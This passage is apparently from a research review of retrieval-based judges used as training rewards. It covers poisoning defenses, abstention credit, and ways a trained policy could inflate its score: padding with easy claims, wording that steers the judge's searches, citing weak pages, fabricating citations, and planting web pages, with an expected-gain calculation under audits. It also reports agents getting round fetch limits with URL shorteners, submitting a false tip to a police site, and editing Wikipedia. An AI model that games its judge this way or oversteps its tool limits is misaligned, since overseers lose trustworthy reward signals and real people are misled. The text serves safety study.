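Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times. Zhou's team probably ran the model calls one after another, since their figure is close to the number of calls. With Mistral, ReliabilityRAG took a median of 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 seconds without the defense. The extra time hardly matters for a single verdict, but a developer who scores millions of answers in training would notice it.

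Later methods try to use less compute or fix weaknesses in earlier ones. *PRA-RAG* (2026) moves the robust aggregation to the retrieval stage to avoid repeated calls to the model. *RAGuard* (2026) still needs one call per document plus one more. It reduced the measured attack success rate to zero on Natural Questions, but it has not been tested against PoisonedRAG. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that the model in RobustRAG still reads each planted text in its raw form, so it converts documents into structured claims first. That should help against planted instructions, but the conversion alone would not remove a false trial result, because the result is itself a claim.

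### One true report against nine wrong pages

The voting guarantee protects whichever answer the majority gives, including a wrong one. Suppose nine of ten pages say the extract is safe for the liver, and the tenth is a hospital's report of three patients with liver failure. The wrong verdict wins 9 to 1, and the attacker doesn't need to plant anything. By the inequality above, that verdict would stand even if honest reports of harm replaced three of the nine pages.

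ReliabilityRAG would drop the hospital's report too, because it contradicts all the others. Ranking it first wouldn't help, since rank only breaks ties between sets of equal size. Weighting the votes could help if the judge had good reliability ratings.

Counting votes makes sense for a claim that each document can settle on its own, such as whether the extract comes in capsules. It is less well suited to the claim that the extract does not harm the liver, because one well-documented case is strong evidence against that claim, while a page whose author has merely seen no harm is weak evidence for it. VeriScore's strict rule on contradictions would let the hospital's report decide the verdict, but it would also let a competitor's planted page decide it. Requiring three contradicting pages would make the competitor's job harder, but the hospital's report would no longer be enough on its own,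 since no threshold can distinguish a single true report from a single false one.

As with the patients' forum posts, a dissenting document is more useful as a reason to search again. ShieldRAG does something like this. It gets a separate answer from each document, then runs a new search for each answer, leaving out the documents that produced those answers. The model writes the final answer from the new documents and its own knowledge. For the extract, the judge would search for cases of liver failure and might find a second hospital or the regulator's file. However, the search covers the same corpus, so the new evidence can also be planted, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. And if the hospital's report is the only one, the second search will find nothing to support it.

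### Scoring an abstention

When the evidence stays divided, the judge should return "can't tell" as its verdict. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tested six models against five poisoning attacks and recorded how often each declined to answer. GPT-5-mini declined 88% to 97% of the time and gave a planted answer at most 10% of the time. Llama 3 declined at most 12% of the time and gave a planted answer in 50% to 92% of cases.

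GPT-5-mini's caution is a good result for a system that answers questions, but a judge's abstention still has to be converted into a score, and attackers can use blocker documents to exploit whichever rule the developer picks. If every unsettled claim earns a credit $c$ between 0 and 1, the adviser's score of 3/4 rises to $(3+c)/4$ when the manufacturer blocks the failed claim about the liver, and falls to $(2+c)/4$ when a competitor blocks the claim about knee pain instead. With $c = 0.5$, the scores are 0.875 and 0.625.

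If an unsettled claim earns credit $c$, blocking a claim that would have failed raises the adviser's score by $c$, and blocking one that would have passed lowers it by $1-c$. These amounts add up to 1, so no fixed credit removes both incentives. A credit of 0 gives the manufacturer no reason to cause an abstention and gives the competitor the strongest reason, while a credit of 1 does the opposite. Leaving unsettled claims out of the score is equivalent to giving them the average score of the other claims, which is 1 in this example.

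A developer could set $c$ by following up a sample of abstentions. If 40% of those claims later proved true, a credit of 0.4 would be right on average, but too high for claims that somebody blocked because they were false. An outcome judge can also withhold the score and search again later, though this could delay the score indefinitely.

### Tracing a verdict back to the text

Cui and Liu developed RAGCharacter to find the exact words that caused a bad answer. It stores the question, the retrieved documents and the full prompt for every answer. When someone flags an answer, the system hides parts of the stored text, runs the model again and checks whether the bad answer disappears.

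In their example, a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One retrieved document correctly names Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a planted note says that the capital is Sydney. As a shortcut, the system first hides the word "Sydney" in the highest-ranked document that contains it. If this fails, it hides whole documents one at a time, which shows that the planted note matters most. It then hides single sentences in the note and finally narrows the best sentence to a short phrase. The search stays manageable because each round tests at most five documents, five sentences and twelve phrases before the final narrowing.

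Cui and Liu score the highlighting with F1, which combines the share of the planted passage that the system highlights with the share of the highlighted text that is planted, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Averaged over the six models, F1 was 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. At most 23% of the highlighted text lay outside the planted passage, compared with 76% to 98% for four older methods that flag whole documents. Older methods adapted to highlight shorter passages reached an F1 of 0.25 to 0.82.

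A judge's verdicts would be harder to trace. The shortcut searches the documents for the wrong answer, but the judge's answer is a label such as "supported", which may not appear in any of them. The system would then depend on the slower search. If eleven planted pages all say the extract is safe, hiding one of them may not change the verdict, and the system stops after three rounds by default.

Tracing also requires someone to suspect the verdict first. Users complain about wrong answers, but nobody may ever look at an individual score in a training run, so a developer would have to pick verdicts for review. Tracing then shows which text moved the verdict, but the reviewer still has to check whether that text is true. If the verdict correctly said that the extract is harmful, tracing would point to the hospital's report just as readily as it points to a planted page.

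## Can a trained policy raise its score by steering which documents the judge reads?

Filters, votes and source ratings act on documents after the search has found them. The answer under review influences the search itself, because the judge extracts claims from the answer and often uses them as search queries. A policy could therefore learn during training to steer the judge toward more favorable evidence without giving better advice or writing any documents.

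### How an answer selects its own evidence

For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, let $C(x, y)$ be the documents that the judge reads and $J$ the score it gives. The policy's reward is then

$$R = J(x, y, C(x, y))$$

The answer appears twice in this formula. If the policy switches from $y$ to a new answer $y'$, the change in its reward has two parts:

$$\big[J(x, y', C(x, y)) - J(x, y, C(x, y))\big] + \big[J(x, y', C(x, y')) - J(x, y', C(x, y))\big]$$

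The first bracket is what the new answer gains if the judge reads the same documents as before, and the second is what it gains because the documents change. Suppose the adviser replaces the herbal extract's botanical name with its brand name and changes nothing else. With the old documents, which include medical journals, the answer still scores 3/4 because nothing in them supports the claim about the liver. A search for the brand name returns shops that call the extract safe, and the score rises to 4/4. The whole gain comes from the second bracket, but training reinforces the total without separating the two.

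A policy can exploit this in three ways. It can make only claims that are easy to support. It can word its claims so that the judge's queries find favourable pages. And if the judge reads the sources the answer cites, the policy can cite weak pages that agree with its claims.

Researchers have observed policies learning to make easy claims. The other two are inferences from how the rewards work, and no published training run appears to have shown either.

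### A judge with Google Search inside the training loop

The best evidence comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, in which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a judge that searches the web. They used online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The model wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, and the training method compared each answer's score with the average of the four. An answer with weak evidence can therefore still be reinforced if its evidence looks slightly better than that of the other three.

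The judge was a faster version of VeriScore that ran on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It took less than 5 seconds per answer, compared with about two minutes for the original. The reward for a correctly formatted answer was

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \, \mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

and an answer in the wrong format received −1. Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the search results support. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added so that the formula never divides by zero. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the one before. The third term rewards relevance. For this term, a language model compares the answer with one from the untrained model and gives 1 if the new answer is better and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and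 relevance count.

The relevance term is there because precision and detail are easy to inflate. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but almost useless. In the notation above, the model had replaced documents about Wildes with documents about immigration law, a subject it knew much better. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

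They then trained the model with different combinations of the three terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
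| Precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu$ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.01, $\mu$ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.1, $\mu$ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. A developer who looked only at the search judge's scores would have picked it as the best of the six. The researchers found that it had filled its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question. This is reward hacking through the choice of claims, and it can work even when none of the pages are false.

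The relevance term fixed most of the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The researchers chose the version without the detail term as their main model, which raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%. The fix was uneven, since the win rate ranged from 65.2% on one benchmark to 47.1% on another, and giving detail more weight brought the hacking back.

The paper also warns that training for precision alone leads to much shorter answers, because one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. In the table, however, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 under the precision-only reward. The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason, because a single supported claim scores only 1/2 while ten score 10/11. Supported claims did fall to 17.5 at an earlier stage, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers.

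A small relevance term can't always prevent padding. Suppose an honest answer about the extract has three supported claims out of four and beats the reference answer. With $\mu$ = 0.1 and no detail term, it scores 3/5 + 0.1 = 0.70. If the adviser adds 20 true facts about herbal medicine in general, the answer scores 23/25 = 0.92, even though it loses the relevance bonus. Answers in the study typically had about 40 claims, so padding would have changed their precision much less. Padding is more likely to raise the score of short answers on obscure subjects.

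Using the original VeriScore instead of the fast version for the final evaluation guards against some quirks of the training judge, but both search Google in the same way. If the policy had also learned wording that attracts favourable pages, its higher scores would have looked like better factuality. No people checked the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that training against one verification system may bias the model towards that system's preferences.

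### What an all-or-nothing score prevents

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) removed partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) gives an answer 1 if the judge finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

Padding an answer with true claims doesn't help under Binary RAR, because any answer with a contradicted claim scores 0. If the score were the share of supported claims, 20 extra true facts would raise the adviser's score from 3/4 to 23/24. Under Binary RAR, extra claims also add risk. If the judge has a 2% chance of objecting to each claim, rightly or wrongly and independently of the others, an answer with five claims passes 90% of the time and one with 24 claims passes 62%.

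The researchers compared the two kinds of reward on Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval, in the last column, tests general answer quality by having a language model compare answers.

| Training | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore as reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

A second research group saw a policy learn to make easy claims. Its model trained on VeriScore drifted towards true statements that were irrelevant or too general to be useful. Training with binary RAR mostly removed false claims and kept the rest. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The stopping rule may explain some of the preserved quality, since the researchers ended training if a checkpoint lost more than 10%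 on any general benchmark.

A yes-or-no score alone does not preserve answer quality, which still fell when the researchers applied a threshold of 0.5 to VeriScore. When they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the policy again added true but less relevant statements. Binary RAR also has the judge read the answer as a whole, so the policy has no list of claims to lengthen.

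The policy can still game an all-or-nothing score by saying less. With a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, it learned to write very short, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this. "I don't know" also gets the full score, and after training the model gave that reply to 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Those replies were mostly sensible, because its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

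A more serious gap for a new herbal extract is that Binary RAR passes any claim that the retrieved pages don't contradict. If none of them discusses the liver, the claim that the extract is harmless passes and the answer scores 1. Under VeriScore, a retrieved page has to support the claim. Under Binary RAR, a policy only has to keep contradicting pages out of the results, which is probably easier than getting a supporting page in. A competitor's planted page also has more effect under Binary RAR, because a single contradiction reduces the whole answer's score to 0.

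The policy in these experiments had little room to steer the search. Before training, the researchers searched Google with a reference answer to each question, saved up to ten pages, and dropped every question with fewer than three. The judge then chose passages only from the saved pages, so the answer's wording could affect which passages it read but could not add new pages. The researchers did this to save time, but it may be the best protection against steering in either study. An outcome judge could not fully copy this method, because the pages it needs don't exist when the training questions are written, and there is no reference answer to search with.

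### Wording that attracts favourable pages

A policy trained against VeriScore determines the exact wording of the judge's Google queries, so training could make the extract's brand name appear throughout the adviser's answers even if the policy has learned nothing about search engines.

However, ordinary rewording may do little to change which documents the judge reads. In the WARP experiments on the open web, differently worded questions often led an agent to the same pages. Using a brand name that only shops use is a bigger change, as is making a vague claim such as "supports liver health", which regulators seldom contradict.

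The nearest observed case concerns the policy's own searches, not the judge's. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes "tool-call hacking" in research agents trained with reinforcement learning to search. The reward covered only the format of the tool calls and the correctness of the final answer. The agents came to rely on a narrow set of tools, whatever the question needed. They also made searches without using the results. Their reasoning did not change when the results changed meaningfully, which shows that a reward can involve evidence without ensuring that the agent uses it.

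A developer could test for steering by estimating the second bracket of the formula above. Another model would reword a sample of the trained policy's claims in neutral terms, using the botanical name, and the judge would search again and rescore the original answers with the new documents. If the scores fall, the original wording had attracted pages more favorable to the answers. The developer would also have to run the test on the model as it was before training, as a baseline, because any rewording changes the search results a little.

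### Citing weak pages that agree

Some judges check an answer against its own citations instead of searching for other sources. Developers of research agents train with such judges because, as *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues, a reward for the final answer alone misses shortcuts and invented statements along the way.

In *DR Tulu* (2025), the judge reads the snippets cited for each claim. It rates their support for the claim as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none), and their relevance as 1 or 0. A separate term measures the share of citations that point to a snippet the agent really retrieved. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines similar ingredients as

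$$R_{\mathrm{cite}} = 0.6 \, \bar{F}_1 + 0.4 \, R_{\mathrm{fmt}}$$

where $\bar{F}_1$ measures how well the cited text fits the claims and $R_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ measures whether the citations are in order. Neither citation formula has a term for who wrote the page.

A clinical trial that found a benefit only in mild cases partially supports the claim that the extract eases knee pain, while a shop's product page fully supports it. If $\bar{F}_1$ combines support and relevance as F1 scores usually do, the trial gets $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5 \approx 0.67$ and the product page gets 1. If the citations have no other faults, the reward is 0.80 for citing the trial and 1.00 for citing the product page.

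The policy could also earn 1.00 by citing the trial and limiting its claim to mild cases, which is what a developer would want. But the formula gives the same score to the bold claim with a poor source, so which one training favours depends on the rest of the reward. If the judge scores confident answers higher, training would favour the bold claim that cites the shop.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses a different trick, which it calls "citation hacking". An agent could cite every document it retrieved to make sure its citations cover every step of the argument. The reward therefore penalizes irrelevant citations. That penalty would not apply to the shop's page, which is relevant. To find out whether a policy is citing poor sources more often, a developer would have to record which sites it cites during training and rate them separately.

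### Invented citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training encourages models to make up sources, which goes further than citing poor ones. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. The study put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to 12 open-weight checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training.

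Asking for citations lowered the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, which had only learned to predict text, but raised it from 34.2% to 73.7% in models with further training. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources produced a fabrication rate 28 points lower than asking for citations did, so length doesn't explain the rise.

This fits reward hacking, if the training rewarded answers that look well sourced, but several other results fit it less well. Most of the rise had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and receives no reward. Naboulsi had also predicted the steepest rise for questions whose real sources are obscure, and this did not happen. One of three checkpoints added to the analysis later was a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations, so the fall in base models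 isn't general. Base models also seldom cite anything, which keeps their rate low whatever the reason.

Naboulsi then built a simple evaluator that saw only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they looked properly formatted. It preferred the fully trained model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference almost disappeared. So a judge that counts citations without opening them would reward an answer for having more of them, even if they were fake. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" reward hacking, because the study did not change any reward during training.

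The study used a language model with web search to check the citations that databases could not confirm. Partway through its 31,980 verdicts, the share it classified as fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations had barely changed. In a training run, a shift like this would change the policy's reward even if the policy's behavior stayed the same.

A citation reward like DR Tulu's would catch most invented sources, because it checks that each citation points to a retrieved snippet. The policy could still choose among real pages, both good and bad.

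### How policies exploit judges that do not search

Research on judges without retrieval can indicate when a policy is likely to find a judge's weaknesses. It applies here only by analogy, because these judges read no outside documents and the tasks are mathematics problems with known answers.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models through self-play, in which a model writes answers, judges them without a reference answer, and trains on its own verdicts. In one run with Gemma-3-12B, the share of answers that passed the judge rose from 65.2% to 81.3%, but accuracy on arithmetic did not improve (24.2% before training and 23.4% after). Two of five runs with this model showed no such rise in the pass rate, so the outcome depends partly on chance. With a Qwen3 model, the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% on average over three runs, while accuracy was about 20%.

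The accuracies are this low because Zhou suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning. This matters, because accuracy limits how far a judge can go wrong. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The pass rate is $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$, so it exceeds the accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - am \leq 1 - a$$

A policy's pass rate can exceed its accuracy by at most 10 points if it is right 90% of the time, but by up to 80 points if it is right 20% of the time. In Zhou's tests with step-by-step reasoning, where accuracy was high, this gap was much smaller. An adviser asked about well-studied medicines would have fairly little to gain from a judge's mistakes, but one asked about a new extract may often be wrong and could gain a lot.

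Using a better judge reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies against judges of various sizes, in 12 combinations. Judges came to accept more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. Policies fooled a judge less deeply if it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start. The results give little support to the idea that the gap in ability between policy and judge determines how fast the judge is fooled, but 12 combinations are too few to settle the matter. Across model families, a judge's size was a poor guide to how deeply it would be fooled. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they would at first have rejected.

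In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's weaknesses a policy finds first. Their judges saw a reference answer but still accepted certain empty or meaningless replies. The researchers multiplied how often the untrained policy produced each kind of reply by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited anything, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. Ranking the kinds by acceptance rate alone identified the right one in only six of those runs.

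Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where most answers fail, so a reply that earns a reward through a trick stands out from the group and changes the policy more. The researchers had also fine-tuned the policy beforehand to produce such replies, because it almost never did so otherwise. Runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation.

If the same rule holds for retrieval, the exploits a policy finds will be habits it already has. Say, as an invented example, that the adviser uses the brand name in 20% of its answers and wins undeserved support in 30% of those, or 6% of all answers. A vague reference to "clinical studies" might win undeserved support 90% of the time but appear in only 1% of answers, or 0.9% of all answers. Testing a judge with the most deceptive answers people can devise may therefore miss the weakness the policy is more likely to exploit. A developer would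 do better to sample the policy's ordinary answers before training and look for common wordings that change the search results.

Zhou also found that requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's works better than using a stronger judge or a panel. On one set of problems, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. This defence requires a judge that can solve the problem, and on programming tasks it made the smallest judge slightly worse.

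A retrieval-based judge could do the equivalent by searching on the user's question before reading the policy's answer. The evidence is then $C(x)$ instead of $C(x, y)$, and the second bracket disappears. A search on the question alone may miss evidence on a specific claim, such as the one about common painkillers, so the judge would still need to look up some claims afterwards. It could keep its notes from the first search and look further if the later results conflict with them. Nobody has tested this approach on open-ended advice, and it would not stop a policy from making only easy claims, because that changes the answer itself.

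## Could a policy plant the documents its judge reads?

A policy that can post on the web could write favourable pages itself, instead of relying on wording its claims to attract pages that other people have written. For example, the adviser that recommended the herbal extract might publish a few enthusiastic reviews, and an outcome judge that searches for reviews six months later could find them.

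A limited search of preprints up to November 2026 found no experiment in which a trained policy planted evidence for its judge. The closest match is *Truthgate* (2026), which studies coding agents that can edit the record of their work before a judge reads it. The agents in that part of the study followed a script, so it shows that editing the record works, but not how often a model would try it on its own. Any estimate of the risk has to combine evidence about its parts.

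### What has to go right for the policy

Training would make planting more common only if five conditions hold:

1. The policy can write text somewhere the judge's retriever looks.
2. The search index picks up the text before the judge gives its verdict.
3. The judge retrieves the text and believes it.
4. The training method credits the higher score to the act of writing the text.
5. The policy tries this at least once.

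Suppose the adviser has posted a false review and a search engine has indexed it. The judge has a 0.6 chance of retrieving the review and, if it does, a 0.4 chance of believing it. Belief raises the adviser's score by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. The expected gain before costs is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.144$$

These numbers are invented, although the first two are close to the exposure and mention rates in the main WARP test. If only half of such reviews get indexed in time, the gain falls to 0.072. Even a reward of this size can matter. In the factuality training by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the whole relevance bonus was 0.1, and it visibly changed how the policy wrote.

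The main downside of planting is the risk of getting caught. If an audit catches a share $d$ of planted reviews, cancels their gain and subtracts a full point each time, the expected gain becomes $0.144(1-d) - d$. This reaches zero when $d$ is about 12.6%, so catching about one planted review in eight would be enough to remove the expected gain. However, the penalty also favours whatever kind of planting the audit misses.

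### Traces that nobody meant to leave

A policy can meet all five conditions without intending to. Anthropic's March 2026 post *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* describes how agents can leave text on the web by accident. BrowseComp is a test in which agents search for obscure facts online. Some commercial websites automatically turn each search query into a lasting page, with the query in its address. As agents repeatedly took the test, their queries accumulated as public pages, and later agents found them. One agent correctly inferred that other AI agents had searched for the same puzzle.

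Those pages held guesses and fragments of questions, not necessarily answers, but they could still affect a judge's verdict. Suppose that while preparing its answer, the adviser searches an online shop for the extract's name and "safe for the liver", and the shop creates a page with that title. A judge like VeriScore, which doesn't open the pages it finds, might count the title as weak support. Training would then reinforce whatever the adviser did in that attempt, including the search.

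An adviser with no access to the web could still spread claims there through its users. If it tells ten thousand people that the extract doesn't harm the liver, some of them will probably repeat this on forums. An outcome judge could mistake their posts for independent reports, although the claim in all of them came from the adviser.

Deliberate planting is more dangerous than an accidental trace because a policy that aims at the judge can choose the best platform and the most convincing wording. It may also be easier to catch, since the plan may appear in the policy's reasoning. Looking for bad intentions in that reasoning won't reveal accidental traces, so a developer who wants to stop both also has to control which documents reach the judge.

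### Can the policy write to the web?

Many policies that learn to search have little opportunity to write. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a search agent built for the open web and trained on a language model's verdicts, with up to 100 tool calls per attempt. During training, its queries go to a cheaper internal search system. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a second language model acts as the search engine and writes the documents it returns. Both designs make it harder for the policy's searches to leave traces on public sites, although *Rufus-Air* gives cost as the reason for its choice.

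Other developers do train models with access to the live internet. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic has been checking such training environments, its evaluations, and its own use of Claude for unintended actions.

The checks have already found models writing to real sites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone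 matching the description in the area".

The model invented an eyewitness account and sent it to an official body. The false tip never reached a detective, and police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An adviser that invented a report of side effects and submitted it through a regulator's form could damage a rival product's record if nobody checked the report.

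In another of the four behaviours, Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages. This is easy to overlook as a form of writing, but creating a short link stores a new record on somebody else's server, so an agent can write to the web even when its only task is to read pages.

None of these models was trying to influence a judge. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and describes most of the cases as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. As Rijo points out, Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so nobody outside the company can tell how common such actions are.

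An agent has also written for Wikipedia, which FActScore uses as its knowledge source. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account that began editing in March 2026 and created several new articles. After volunteers flagged its writing as machine-made, the account said it was an AI agent built with Claude. Its articles covered Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight, and it later wrote that it had chosen these subjects, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

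Wikipedia's editors blocked the account within days, partly because volunteers review every new article. Later that month they reported a second suspected agent, which had edited a range of articles through residential proxies (other people's home internet connections) and ignored warnings. Both were easy to catch, but a small change to an existing article might last longer, especially if the agent made few edits and its writing was harder to recognise as AI-generated. Some editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was an autonomous agent, and there is no sign that anyone was training it on a judge's scores.

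### Would the text arrive in time and convince the judge?

A judge that scores an answer within seconds will not find a page the policy posted while writing that answer. But the page may help later answers in the same training run, since some AI search tools began citing posts about the "Cactus Gravity Protocol" within days. An outcome judge scores the answer months later, by which time it may find the page.

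In the WARP tests, text added to existing pages reached agents and changed their reports. A policy has a further advantage because it makes the claims being judged and could plant text that supports them.

Research on leaked test answers gives further evidence that a model that searches can retrieve text about a test. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent looks up a test question and finds a page derived from the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test on HuggingFace, a site for sharing datasets. In one recorded case, an agent replaced its own answer with the one in the dataset. When the researchers blocked HuggingFace, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

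The effect varied between tests. On GPQA, a set of science questions, finding the leaked dataset gave no overall advantage. Later, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguished milder leaks from complete ones. An agent may see only a URL that names the test, find the article the question was based on, or find the answer itself.

Anthropic ran into the same problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. An improved detector flagged 11 answers that a team of agents had reached in an unintended way. After Anthropic updated its list of blocked pages and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight correctly, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

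These studies are better evidence about whether agents find a document than about whether a judge would believe a planted one. The leaked answers were correct, so the agents had good reason to trust them, whereas a planted review would have to pass for honest evidence. The agents were also taking a test rather than acting as judges.

### Would training credit the act?

Search agents often learn by comparison with their other attempts at the same question, as in the factuality training. In the version that *To Answer or to Abstain* uses, an attempt's advantage is its reward $R_i$ relative to the group:

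$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the adviser makes eight attempts to answer the question about the sore knee. Seven score 0.2, and the one that planted a review scores 0.8. The mean is 0.275 and the standard deviation is 0.198, so the planting attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. In the set-up that *PROGRESS* (2026) describes, the reward covers the whole attempt and training adjusts only text that the policy generated. The policy generated the planted review, so training would make the policy more likely to write something similar.

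This example assumes that the planted review helps only one attempt, but it can also help the others, which often protects the developer. If the other seven attempts also recommend the extract, the judge may find the same review when it searches the web to grade them. If it does, all eight attempts score 0.8, every advantage is zero, and training doesn't reinforce the planting. Group comparison rewards a planted page mainly when the page helps only the attempt that wrote it, for example because no other attempt recommended that brand.

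The protection disappears when a developer uses the judge's scores to choose between finished models. Suppose two adviser models recommend different products, and one has posted favourable pages about its product across the web. Those pages raise the judge's scores for all of that model's answers but not for its rival's, so the developer keeps the wrong model.

Delay weakens the link further. An outcome judge gives its verdict months after the advice, so the developer has to store a record of each attempt and train on it later. If the adviser posted the review during another task, the reward for the advice never reinforces the posting. This is probably the hardest of the five conditions for a current system to meet.

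### Would a policy ever try it?

Training can't reinforce an act that never occurs. Say an untrained adviser posts a supporting review once in 100,000 answers. One pass through the training questions used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues produces about 16,000 answers. The chance of at least one planted review is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{16{,}000} \approx 15\%$$

Using the rates from the earlier example, the chance that the judge retrieves and believes at least one planted document is about 4%. With a million answers, it is about 91%. So even an extremely rare act can be rewarded in a large enough run, although one rewarded attempt may not be enough to make the policy do it regularly.

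Agents often find weaknesses in how people score them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tasks in a closed workspace and studies how they exploit features such as a metadata file or the program that reads their results. Agents find these features through normal exploration during the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) places optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Across seven models, the average share of runs with reward hacking ranged from 21% to 76%.

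*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that found the answer key in its environment and cited it in its recorded reasoning. Another agent learned to phrase its output the way the judge preferred, which raised its score without making it better at identifying defects.

All these shortcuts were easy for the agent to reach, usually in its own workspace. Planting a review takes more steps. The policy has to post it somewhere public and then wait for a search engine to find the page, which may not happen. In the training runs by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited only tricks they already produced fairly often. So a policy might be more likely to start planting reviews because it had learned to promote products in another task than because it came up with the idea while giving advice.

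*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) skips the discovery problem by giving a policy write access to the software that scores its code, so the policy can corrupt the scoring and get high rewards for wrong solutions. The paper stresses that this is a testbed. It does not claim that developers typically set up coding systems this way, because it is simple to deny an agent access to its tests. A judge that searches the open web differs because anyone who can post online can write to part of what it reads.

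### A bet settled by an edited map

A case from November 2025 suggests how people may behave when money depends on a single document. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, settled some bets on the war in Ukraine by consulting an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. One bet was on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by mid-November.

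404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that a map of Ukraine's front line showed a false Russian advance on 15 November, around the time a Polymarket bet on the war was settled, and that the advance then disappeared from the map. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, users had staked $1.3 million on this market, and some winners stood to make returns of up to 33,000%.

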